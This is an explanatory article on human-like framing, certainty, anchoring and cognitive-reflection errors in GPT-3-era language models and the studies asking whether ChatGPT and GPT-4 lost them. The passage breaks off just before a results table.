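# Human-like framing and choice biases in GPT-3-era language models, and whether later models lost them

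## The human experiments and the models that were given them

A cognitive bias is a regular departure from logic or consistent choice in how people judge and decide. Psychologists have documented such biases since the early 1970s, mostly with vignettes, which are short written scenarios that end in a question. A language model is a program that predicts the likely next word in a text. Because vignettes are text, researchers can give them to language models as well as to people. From 2022, a number of researchers did so, many of them starting with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020.

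GPT-3 models often gave the same answers as people, including the same mistakes. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) reported in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* that these mistakes had largely disappeared in OpenAI's later models, ChatGPT and GPT-4. But Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Instructed to Bias* that human-like biases grew stronger with the kind of training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The two teams used different tests and partly different models, so comparing their results requires knowing what each test measures and how each model was trained.

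### Framing and anchoring

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options in different words. The best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), which asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A.

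A second group of 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under program C, 400 people would die. Under program D, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, and 78% chose the gamble. C is the same program as A, because saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die, and D is the same as B. The change of wording lowered the share choosing the certain outcome by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

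Their explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and that each further life (or dollar) counts for less as the total grows. Saving 600 people then seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 looks worse than saving 200 for certain. Likewise, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 certain deaths. People therefore avoid risk when they see gains and take risks when they see losses, and the wording affects which they see. Tversky and Kahneman argued that a change of wording should not reverse a preference, just as a change of position should not alter a walker's view of which of two neighboring mountains is taller.

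Each student saw only one version, so no student could give contradictory answers. Researchers infer the effect by comparing the groups, which differed only in the wording they read. With a language model, they can put both versions to the same respondent in separate conversations, so that it answers the second with no memory of the first, which is hard to do with a person.

Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in a 1974 paper, *Judgment under Uncertainty*, with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. Participants watched the wheel stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

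### Puzzles with a tempting answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005, consists of three short arithmetic puzzles. In the most famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

Most people think of ten cents first. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, and so

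*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10
2*x* = 0.10
*x* = 0.05

The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05. The tempting answer, ten cents, comes from subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, as though the bat cost $1.00 rather than $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

In another of Frederick's puzzles, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets. The answer is five minutes, because each machine makes one widget in five minutes however many are running, but the pattern of the numbers suggests 100. In the remaining puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. The answer is day 47, one doubling earlier, but many people halve the 48 and say day 24.

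The arithmetic is easy, but people do badly at it. Hagendorff and colleagues report that 41% of answers in the original study, which had 3,428 participants, were correct. A common explanation divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1), which produces the answer of ten cents, and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2), which would catch the mistake if the person used it. Hagendorff and colleagues caution that a person can also reach the tempting answer through faulty deliberate reasoning.

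The CRT is useful for comparing people with machines because its wrong answers are informative. An intuitive error is the wrong answer that the puzzle is designed to make tempting, such as ten cents. Any other wrong answer is an atypical error, including nonsense and failure to understand the task. A weak language model may get every puzzle wrong without resembling a person, so only a high rate of intuitive errors suggests a human-like pattern.

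Like the CRT, semantic illusions tempt people into a wrong answer, but they require no arithmetic. Psychologists use the term for questions that contain a hidden false assumption. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. For comparison with their own participants, Hagendorff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on semantic illusions in which 52% of 61 people gave the tempting answer. Testing models on both semantic illusions and the CRT is useful because if a model fails at both, poor arithmetic cannot be the whole reason.

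### The certainty effect

The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome strong enough to conflict with the same chooser's choices between risky outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky published the standard demonstration in 1979. Their amounts were in Israeli pounds, which later writers usually turn into dollars. People made two choices:

- $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000 and otherwise nothing. Here 80% of people took the certain $3,000.
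- A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000. Here 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000.

The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, that division should make no difference. The theory holds that a consistent chooser acts as if each outcome had a fixed value, its utility *u*, and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Let the utility of winning nothing be zero. Then the two majority choices imply

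*u*(3,000) > 0.80 × *u*(4,000)
0.20 × *u*(4,000) > 0.25 × *u*(3,000), which, multiplied by four, is 0.80 × *u*(4,000) > *u*(3,000)

These cannot both be true, whatever utilities a person attaches to the two sums.

Neither choice is irrational on its own. The gamble in the first pair is worth $3,200 on average, more than the certain $3,000, but a cautious person can reasonably turn it down. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money. The certain $3,000 then has a utility of about 54.8 and the gamble an expected utility of about 50.6, so this person takes the certain $3,000. In the second pair, the expected utility is about 13.7 for the $3,000 option and 12.6 for the $4,000 option, so the same person chooses $3,000 again. Someone who cares only about the average amount takes the $4,000 option both times, which is also consistent. Most people take the certain $3,000 in the first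 pair and the $4,000 option in the second, and no set of utilities can produce that pattern.

Papers on language models do not always distinguish the certainty effect from plain caution. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) describe the effect as preferring guaranteed outcomes to risky ones of slightly higher expected value. Itzhak and colleagues likewise write as if a rational agent always took the option with the higher expected value, which would make taking the certain $3,000 a mistake in itself. Their measurement is better than their definition, because they compare a model's choices in the two situations and count the shift between them.

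Tversky and Kahneman repeated the demonstration in 1981 with smaller sums, and one participant in ten played for real money. In one group, 78% chose $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $45. In a second group, only 42% chose a 25% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $45. A third group faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, which offered either $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45. Participants had to choose between these before the first stage was played. Their overall chances were therefore 25% for $30 or 20% for $45, the same as the second group's, but 74% chose the $30.

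The two-stage game shows a framing effect, since the options were identical and only their description differed. Tversky and Kahneman regarded this as a more serious violation than the ordinary certainty effect. The certainty effect conflicts with the axioms of expected utility, which a critic might reject, but a preference that depends on the description of the options is much harder to defend.

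### Wrong answers and inconsistent answers

Ten cents is the wrong answer for what the ball costs, as anyone can show by adding up the prices. A person who subtracts in every puzzle of this type will be consistent but wrong every time.

Neither choice in the disease problem is wrong on its own. One health official may prefer to save 200 people for certain, and another may think it worth gambling to save everyone. The error is for the same person to choose the certain outcome under one description of the problem and the gamble under the other. A researcher therefore needs that person's answers to both descriptions to find a framing reversal, whereas a CRT error can be found by checking a single answer against the correct one.

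Inconsistency can still be costly, as another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems shows. They asked 150 people to make two decisions together. In one, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Each choice is defensible, and 73% of respondents made both. Together, though, they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether one wins or loses. Only 3% had picked that pair. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them chose the better one.

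The Moses question belongs with the CRT, because "two" is a wrong answer to it. The certainty effect belongs with framing. Anchoring resembles both. There is a true percentage of African countries in the United Nations, so an estimate can be wrong, but the evidence of anchoring is the difference between estimates made after different spins of the wheel. A group's estimates could therefore be far off without any anchoring.

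Training can teach a language model that the ball costs five cents, or teach it a method that works for all such puzzles. The disease problem has no right answer, so training could only make the model's answers to the two versions agree. They might agree for reasons unrelated to any preference about saving lives. For example, a model that always picked the first program listed would never reverse its choice if the order stayed the same. An improvement on the CRT is therefore weak evidence about coherence, meaning choices that fit together as if they served one stable set of preferences.

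### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The original GPT-3 was a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Its largest version, davinci, had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books. OpenAI also offered three smaller versions, ada, babbage and curie. A base model continues whatever text it receives. It may answer a question, but it may also produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

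Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of instructions being followed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it further by rewarding the answers human raters prefer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how the company combined the two to make a family of models called InstructGPT. First, hired workers wrote good answers to requests from customers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, workers compared different answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

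This took less than 2% of the computation and data used in the original training, and OpenAI thought of it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Even so, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. But the raters compared answers to one request at a time, so the procedure did not directly reward a model for giving matching answers to two versions of the same problem.

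The models' names have caused confusion. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of withdrawn models, classes davinci as a base model and text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as InstructGPT models. Many researchers called all four GPT-3, but OpenAI counted the last two as GPT-3.5. Machida (2023) asked about this on Microsoft's support forum, in *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, and a moderator answered from OpenAI's index of models. According to that index, text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, a newer base model trained on text and computer code, and text-davinci-003 improved on text-davinci-002.

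Not every InstructGPT model was trained with RLHF. OpenAI said in a footnote to its 2022 announcement that the versions it offered to customers used a "similar but slightly different training method". Scale AI, one of the firms through which OpenAI found its raters, explains in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* that text-davinci-002 had supervised training on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had scored highly. OpenAI introduced full RLHF with text-davinci-003.

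ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it had trained ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model using much the same method as for InstructGPT. The main addition was that trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and confirmed in its technical report that the model was trained by text prediction followed by RLHF, but withheld the model's size and the details of its training data.

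| Model | Released | Starting point | Training beyond text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | the original GPT-3 | none |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | instruction tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | 2022 | improves on text-davinci-002 | instruction tuning and RLHF |
| ChatGPT (first version) | 2022 | a GPT-3.5 model | instruction tuning and RLHF, with conversations |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | a new base model | RLHF, few details published |

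The model that Hagendorff and colleagues call GPT-3-davinci-003 had already been through RLHF, so their comparison of it with ChatGPT is between two tuned models. Itzhak and colleagues compare davinci with text-davinci-002 to measure the effect of instruction tuning, but the base model differs too. Davinci was trained mostly on ordinary text, while the base model for text-davinci-002 was trained on a good deal of code. Their comparisons within other model families better isolate the effect of tuning, because they compare a base model with its own tuned version. They could not do this for GPT-4 because OpenAI never released its base version.

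Binz and Schulz call their model "Davinci" when describing their method, which could mean the base model or one of its tuned successors. The label davinci-002 is more confusing, because Itzhak and colleagues and Scale AI use it as shorthand for text-davinci-002, while OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes a later base model made to replace the original ones. Rerunning the old experiments would be the obvious way to clear this up, but OpenAI shut down the whole older line of models on January 4, 2024, after announcing its retirement in *GPT-4 API general availability* in July 2023.

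The later models also differ from the earlier ones in how they answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, either because a user asks for them or because it learned to in training. A language model produces one word at a time and processes the whole text again before each new word, including its own output, so the written steps can serve as a working memory. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem with a notepad. In the bat-and-ball problem, a model that writes down the equation can use it in the next line, whereas a model that answers in a single phrase has to produce "five cents" straight away.

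Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each word. Binz and Schulz, like Hagendorff and colleagues, set it to 0, so the model always takes the most probable word and the same question should produce the same answer every time. When 72% of 152 students choose program A, the figure reflects differences among people, but asking a model the same question 152 times at temperature 0 adds nothing. To get percentages from models, researchers vary the questions instead. Hagendorff and colleagues gave each model 200 different questions, 50 for each of the three CRT puzzles and 50 semantic illusions. Itzhak and colleagues generated hundreds of versions of each problem from templates, changing the amounts and the order of the options. Because the base models tended to reply with further questions, they compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the possible answers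 and counted the most probable one as its choice.

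## The case that GPT-3 chose and erred like a person

GPT-3 learned to predict text people had written, so it might reproduce their mistakes along with their knowledge. Several research groups tested this in 2022 and 2023. In the broadest study, Binz and Schulz treated GPT-3 as a participant in a psychology experiment, giving it twelve vignettes, more than 13,000 choices between gambles, and three longer tasks in which it had to use earlier observations.

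In their published article, Binz and Schulz identify the model only as "Davinci". It cannot have been text-davinci-003, because they posted their main results in June 2022 and submitted the article in October, and OpenAI did not release text-davinci-003 until the end of November. They therefore used either davinci itself or an earlier tuned version, neither of which had been through full RLHF.

### Twelve vignettes

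Binz and Schulz took the vignettes from the psychology literature and judged whether each answer was correct and whether it was human-like. An answer counted as human-like if it was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. Where a problem offered only the correct option and the common mistake, they added a third option so that a model could also fail in a way people do not. GPT-3 answered six of the twelve problems correctly, and all twelve of its answers counted as human-like.

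One of GPT-3's mistakes was on the Linda problem, which describes a woman as single, outspoken, very bright and deeply concerned with social justice. GPT-3 had to say whether Linda was most probably a bank teller, a bank teller active in the feminist movement, or a member of the National Rifle Association. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so "bank teller" must be at least as probable. GPT-3 chose the feminist bank teller, as most people do.

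The hospital problem compares a hospital with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. It asks which had more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more. It would pass 60% on about 15% of days, compared with about 7% for the larger one. GPT-3 gave the usual human answer, that the two would be about the same.

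In another problem, a patient has one of two invented diseases, a common one (80% likely) or a rare one (20% likely). One test is positive for 90% of patients with the common disease and 20% of the rest. Another is positive for 90% of patients with the rare disease and 10% of the rest. A doctor relying on the test for the rare disease would diagnose 90% of patients correctly, against 88% with the other test. People tend to prefer the test they expect to come out positive, which here is the test for the common disease, and GPT-3 chose it too.

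GPT-3 also gave the tempting wrong answer to all three CRT puzzles: ten cents, 100 minutes and 24 days. These are its most telling mistakes, because the puzzles don't list options and GPT-3 could have given any number. Hagendorff and colleagues later found the same tendency in text-davinci-003, which made the intuitive error 80% of the time.

GPT-3 did better than most people on two problems. One was the cab problem, which is set in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The witness would correctly call 12% of all cabs blue (80% of 15%) and wrongly call another 17% blue (20% of 85%), so the chance that the cab was blue is 12/29, or about 41%. People commonly forget how rare blue cabs are, but GPT-3 answered 0.4.

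In the psychologist Peter Wason's card selection task, participants see four cards, marked A, K, 4 and 7. They must choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. Only A and 7 could break the rule. Most people pick A and 4, but GPT-3 picked A and 7.

The other problems GPT-3 answered correctly were easier, and three of them come from research on young children. One of these asks whether a man who took a deadly pill and a harmless one could still have died if he hadn't taken the deadly one.

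The score of twelve out of twelve is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every correct answer counted as human-like and a model that made no mistakes would have scored the same. The evidence that GPT-3 resembled people comes from the eight problems that people usually get wrong. GPT-3 made the typical human mistake on six of them and answered the other two correctly. It made no other kind of mistake, which is still striking for a model trained to predict text, but the result rests on a handful of problems, each tried in only one wording.

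### Choices between gambles

The 13,000 gambles came from a dataset built to study human choice. Each states the amounts and probabilities of two options. Binz and Schulz scored the choices by regret, the difference between the average payoff of the better option and that of the option chosen. Davinci did better than chance but worse than people, and the three smaller models did no better than chance. They then tried twelve wordings of the question on 2,500 of the gambles. With ten of the wordings, Davinci again did better than chance but worse than people, and with the other two it did not clearly beat chance.

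Regret shows how well a chooser maximizes money, but not whether it has human biases. To look for biases, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 the problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and compared the answers in pairs. They set the temperature to 1, recorded the probability of each answer and varied the order of the options. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of choosing the riskier option in the two problems of a pair. The measure of bias is the log-odds ratio:

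ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)]

The number is zero if the choice does not shift between the two problems in a pair. Binz and Schulz arranged each pair so that a positive number means the choice shifts in the same direction as people's choices do.

In the first problem of their framing pair, the player has just received $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the player has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both problems, the certain option leaves the player with $1,500, and the gamble gives an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-3 took the gamble with a probability of 62% in the loss version and 52% in the gain version. The odds are 1.61 and 1.06, and the log-odds ratio is about 0.41.

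Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 showed three of six biases: a framing effect, a certainty effect and an overweighting of small probabilities, meaning that a difference between 1% and 2% counts for more than one between 41% and 42%. They did not find these three:

- The reflection effect is a preference for safe options among gains and risky ones among losses. (The article's one-line definition has this the wrong way round.)
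- The isolation effect is a change of preference when a choice is presented in stages, as in the two-stage game.
- Magnitude perception means treating the difference between $10 and $20 as more important than that between $110 and $120.

Binz and Schulz list GPT-3's choice probabilities in an appendix, where the results are less clear-cut than in the count of three out of six. The table compares some of them with the choices of Kahneman and Tversky's participants.

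| Change from one problem to the other | People choosing the riskier option | GPT-3's probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcomes described as gains, then as losses | 16% → 69% | 52% → 62% |
| $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, then both probabilities divided by four | 20% → 65% | 28% → 22% |
| $2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 1% risk of nothing, then both options without a 66% chance of $2,400 | 18% → 83% | 20% → 39% |
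| Losing $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of losing $4,000, then both probabilities divided by four | 92% → 42% | 69% → 38% |
| A 90% chance of $3,000 or a 45% chance of $6,000, then chances of 0.2% and 0.1% | 14% → 73% | 6% → 49% |
| $5 for certain or a 0.1% chance of $5,000, then the same amounts as losses | 72% → 17% | 10% → 83% |
| A 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, then the same chances as a two-stage game | 65% → 22% | 22% → 67% |

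GPT-3 showed a small framing effect, 10 percentage points compared with 53 for people, and leaned toward the gamble under both descriptions. It showed the certainty effect, shifting its choices as people do, in the $2,400 problem and the problem about losses, but not in the standard demonstration with $3,000 and $4,000. There it favored the $3,000 both times, as a consistent, cautious chooser would. Itzhak and colleagues later found no certainty effect in base GPT-3.

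The evidence on small probabilities is also mixed. GPT-3 became much more willing to try for $6,000 when both chances were tiny, as people do. But people also tend to prefer a lottery ticket to its average value in cash, and a small certain loss to a tiny chance of a large one. Kahneman and Tversky explained both preferences by proposing that people overweight small probabilities. GPT-3 did the opposite, taking $5 over the lottery ticket and risking a $5,000 loss rather than accepting the small certain one.

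The two-stage game matters most for judging whether GPT-3's choices were coherent. Binz and Schulz correctly report that GPT-3 lacked the human isolation effect, but the description still strongly affected its choices. Its probability of choosing the $4,000 option rose by about 44 percentage points when the same chances were presented as a two-stage game, whereas the share of humans choosing it fell by 43. This is also a framing effect, four times the size of the one for which GPT-3 was scored as human-like. Testing only for shifts in the human direction can therefore miss a large inconsistency.

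### The disease problem

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, found a closer match to human framing. They gave the disease problem to a model they call "davinci-002", which at that date can only have been text-davinci-002. They used eight population sizes from 60 to 6,000, including the original 600, and eleven probabilities, including the original one in three. They also swapped the labels and the order of the options, for a total of 704 prompts.

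When the chance of saving everyone was below one half, as in the original experiment, the model chose the gamble in 11.3% of prompts worded in terms of people saved and 60.0% of prompts worded in terms of people dying. That gap of almost 49 points is in the same direction as the one Tversky and Kahneman found among students, and close to its size of 50 points. This is the best single piece of evidence that a GPT-3 model chose like a person, because the effect also holds for many numbers that were not in the original experiment and does not come from the order of the options.

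The framing effect does not hold at every probability. When the chance of saving everyone was one half, the model gambled in 21.9% of the "saved" prompts and 46.9% of the "die" prompts. When the chance was above one half, it gambled in 84.4% and 93.8%, and the gap fell from 25 points to about 9. Yet both options had the same expected number of survivors in every prompt. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might also choose the gamble under both descriptions when it is likely to succeed, but they did not test people on these versions.

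They mainly studied code generation, using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing version of GPT-3, and CodeGen, a similar model from the software company Salesforce. In the experiment they call framing, they placed an irrelevant function before each of 164 programming tasks. Codex solved 33% of the tasks without the extra function and between 2% and 11% with it, depending on what the function contained. On average, it copied the irrelevant line into its own answer 81% of the time. CodeGen behaved similarly. This is a weakness, but the added text distracted the models, which is not a framing effect in the usual sense.

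### Anchoring and other effects

The evidence on anchoring is much weaker. Jones and Steinhardt adapted a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman, using 14 questions, such as how long the Mississippi River is. They asked a version of GPT-3 they call "davinci-001" for an estimate, then asked again after telling it that the true figure was above or below a number that was 20% or 50% off.

With anchors 50% away, 42.9% of GPT-3's estimates moved toward the anchor and 10.7% moved away from it. With anchors 20% away, the figures were 28.6% and 10.7%. On average, 41% of the answers were gibberish. Each distance had 28 answers (14 questions, each with an upper and a lower anchor), so in total 20 estimates moved toward the anchor and 6 moved away.

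Jones and Steinhardt also found that 67% of the changed estimates were identical to the anchor. A text predictor can easily learn to repeat a number from the prompt, which differs from the human pattern of adjusting away from a number but not far enough. The anchors were also relevant to the questions. "The length of the Mississippi River is greater than 1,000 miles" is a true statement about the river, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune.

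Codex did show something closer to adjustment. When the prompt included a similar but faulty function, Codex often worked lines from that function into a new solution without copying all of it. Given at least one line of the correct solution, it reproduced a loop from the faulty function in 32% to 61% of its answers, and some of those answers were correct.

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge, in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found no anchoring in text-davinci-003. They reasoned that anchoring requires uncertainty and that GPT-3 had already learned the answers to the usual questions. So they gave it a number that was either small (10 to 29) or large (71 to 90), then had it estimate the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols in a piece of computer code. The average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones, a difference easily explained by chance. In three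 other versions, large anchors produced slightly lower estimates than small ones, the reverse of anchoring.

These results do not directly contradict those of Jones and Steinhardt, because the models and tasks were different. The comparison question in the human experiment makes people consider the anchor as a possible answer, but a number assigned to an unrelated variable in a line of code does not prompt that comparison. Together, the two studies leave open whether GPT-3 models had a human-like anchoring effect.

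Shaki and colleagues did find four other effects known from human psychology. Psychologists usually measure these by how quickly people respond, but a language model's response time depends on the length of the text, so they measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. They often put spaces between letters to make the task harder.

- In the priming effect, people recognize a word faster after a related word. When the prompt presented the earlier word in a sentence, the model's confidence in recognizing four-letter words was 0.76 after a related word and 0.56 after an unrelated one.
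- In the distance effect, people compare two things more quickly when their sizes are far apart. The model was more confident in such cases for animals and numbers, but not for the order of letters, and for months the effect was reversed.
- The SNARC effect is an association of small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right. It appeared in seven of the eight tests in which the size of the number mattered.
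- In the size congruity effect, people are quicker when the larger animal's name is in larger print. With capital letters in place of large print, the model's confidence rose from 0.67 to 0.74 on one set of animals. Results for numbers were mixed.

These findings support the case for human likeness in a way the famous vignettes cannot. GPT-3's training data probably described the effects, but as Shaki and colleagues point out, it is hard to see how a description of people recognizing related words faster would lead a model to give such words higher probabilities. They suggest that the model may have developed something like the "mental number line" that psychologists use to explain the distance effect. They also note that priming has a simpler explanation, because related words often occur near each other in text. None of the four effects involves a preference, so they are weak evidence that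 GPT-3's choices were human-like.

### Learning from observations

In Binz and Schulz's longer tasks, GPT-3 behaved differently from people even where it performed well. One task asks for repeated choices between two options with unknown, variable payoffs. After four fixed trials, the player has either one free choice or six. People with six choices left try the less familiar option more often, because they can still use what they learn. GPT-3 earned more than people overall, with an average regret of 2.72 against 3.24, but the number of choices left did not affect which option it picked. It also tended to pick the option it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz attribute this partly to its training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

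In another task, the player picks one of two spaceships, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time, and then trades with an alien there for treasure. Suppose a ship lands on the other ship's usual planet and the player finds treasure. A player acting from habit will take the same ship again. A player who plans, using knowledge of how the ships work, will take the other ship, which usually flies to that planet. People do some of both, whereas GPT-3's choices fitted planning. This seems inconsistent with its answers to the CRT, where it gave the quick answer every time.

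GPT-3 failed a test of causal reasoning. Binz and Schulz told it which of three substances were present in 20 wine casks and then described how the substances affect each other. If substance A produces both B and C, adding B by hand should not make C more likely, but it should if B produces A, which produces C. People distinguish the two cases, but GPT-3 made identical predictions for both. Its predictions for casks with B added by hand were correct in the first case, probably by accident.

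### Altered vignettes and familiar problems

Binz and Schulz themselves raised the most serious objection to the vignette results. When they slightly changed four of the problems, GPT-3 gave answers that they classed as unlike human mistakes.

In the cab problem, every cab is green or blue, but when asked for the probability that the cab was black, GPT-3 answered 0.2. When the cards in Wason's task were listed as 4, 7, A and K, it switched from the correct A and 7 to A and K, although nothing on the back of K could break the rule. It still answered ten cents when the CRT puzzle was changed to read "The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat". When the problem about deadly pills was rewritten as one about colored objects that make a box sound, GPT-3 said that a green object would set off the box on its own, then said that it would not.

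A person seems unlikely to make some of these mistakes, particularly the one about the black cab. The altered bat puzzle is a less convincing example, because someone reading quickly might miss the repeated "bat" and answer ten cents, just as most people miss that Moses had no Ark. Binz and Schulz report no human answers to the altered versions, so their classification is a judgment about what people would do. In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) similarly say of the reordered cards that context affects people's answers too, though perhaps in different ways.

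The alterations nevertheless suggest that GPT-3 recognized familiar problems. In the Max Planck Society press release *Artificial Intelligence from a psychologist’s point of view*, Binz says that GPT-3 may already have learned the Linda problem and people's usual reply. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models* (Stella, Hills and Kenett, 2023) repeats the concern that human-like results may come from reproducing what people have written. An error in the preprint's version of Wason's task also suggests recognition. The prompt says that each card has a number on one side and a colored patch on the other, which makes no sense for cards showing A and K, but GPT-3 still gave the textbook answer.

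Binz and Schulz introduced the gambles and longer tasks to avoid this problem, because a computer program generated the prompts. That works for the 13,000 gambles but not for the test of biases, which used Kahneman and Tversky's own problems and amounts. Still, memory cannot explain all the results. A model that repeated the published findings would have switched from $3,000 to $4,000 in the best-known problem, and GPT-3 did not. GPT-3 also would not have needed to recognize the original disease problem to show a framing effect with 1,500 or 3,000 people.

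The broader evidence for human likeness is weaker. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran text-davinci-003 through 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. They could analyze only eight, and the model reproduced the original result in three of those. According to Shaki and colleagues, the other six studies could not be analyzed because the model gave nearly the same answer every time, whatever the condition, rather than varying as a group of people would.

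Binz and Schulz softened their verdict between the preprint and the published article. In the preprint, they ask whether GPT-3 could pass as a human in a psychology experiment and conclude that, on the vignettes alone, it could not. They drop that answer in the published article and call the results difficult to interpret. In both versions, they say GPT-3 might pass as a valid subject in some of the experiments.

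GPT-3 models gave the typical human wrong answer to several standard puzzles, and text-davinci-002 showed a framing effect almost as large as the human one on the disease problem. These similarities do not show that the models reached their answers the way people do, and Shiffrin and Mitchell think it unlikely that GPT-3 used the explicit reasoning that some people apply to such problems. When the wording departed from the standard version, or the choice came in an unusual form, GPT-3 was often inconsistent in ways that people are not.

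## The case that the errors vanished with ChatGPT and GPT-4

The main evidence that later models stopped making these mistakes comes from *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, published in *Nature Computational Science*. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave the same trick questions to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The weakest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. The larger GPT-3 models fell for the tricks more often than people did, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 usually avoided them.

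### Two hundred trick questions

Binz and Schulz had used famous puzzles in one wording each, so GPT-3 might have recognized them. Hagendorff and colleagues instead wrote 150 new puzzles, 50 modeled on each of the three in the CRT:

- **Prices.** A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but 40 cents is tempting.
- **Machines.** If 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, how long do 4 people take to tailor 4? The answer is seven hours, but the pattern suggests four.
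- **Doubling.** A patch of mold doubles every hour and covers a loaf of bread in 16 hours. It covers half the loaf after 15 hours, but eight is tempting.

The other 50 questions were semantic illusions. One asks how many dwarves befriended Cinderella, and another asks where whales have their gills. Answering correctly required recognizing that something was wrong with the question.

The researchers asked each model each question separately, at temperature 0, and classified each answer as correct, an intuitive error or an atypical error. For comparison, they also recruited 500 people and excluded 45, leaving 455.

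The semantic illusions needed an extra check, because a model can only overlook a false assumption if it has the knowledge to spot it. One question asks which famous artist designed la Sagrada Familia, "located in Madrid". The tempting answer is Antoni Gaudí, who designed the church, but it is in Barcelona. When a model gave the tempting answer, the researchers asked it in a new conversation where la Sagrada Familia is. If it got that wrong, they reclassified its first answer as atypical. They also classified answers such as "Francisco Goya", from the babbage version of GPT-3, as atypical. They counted GPT-4's answer as correct because it said that the church is in Barcelona and that Gaudí designed it.

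This check makes the intuitive errors on the illusions more meaningful because it shows that the model could produce the relevant fact when asked directly. It does not show whether the fact played any part in the model's first answer.

### From nonsense to tempting errors to correct answers

The table gives the results for people and for seven of the ten models. The remaining answers were atypical.

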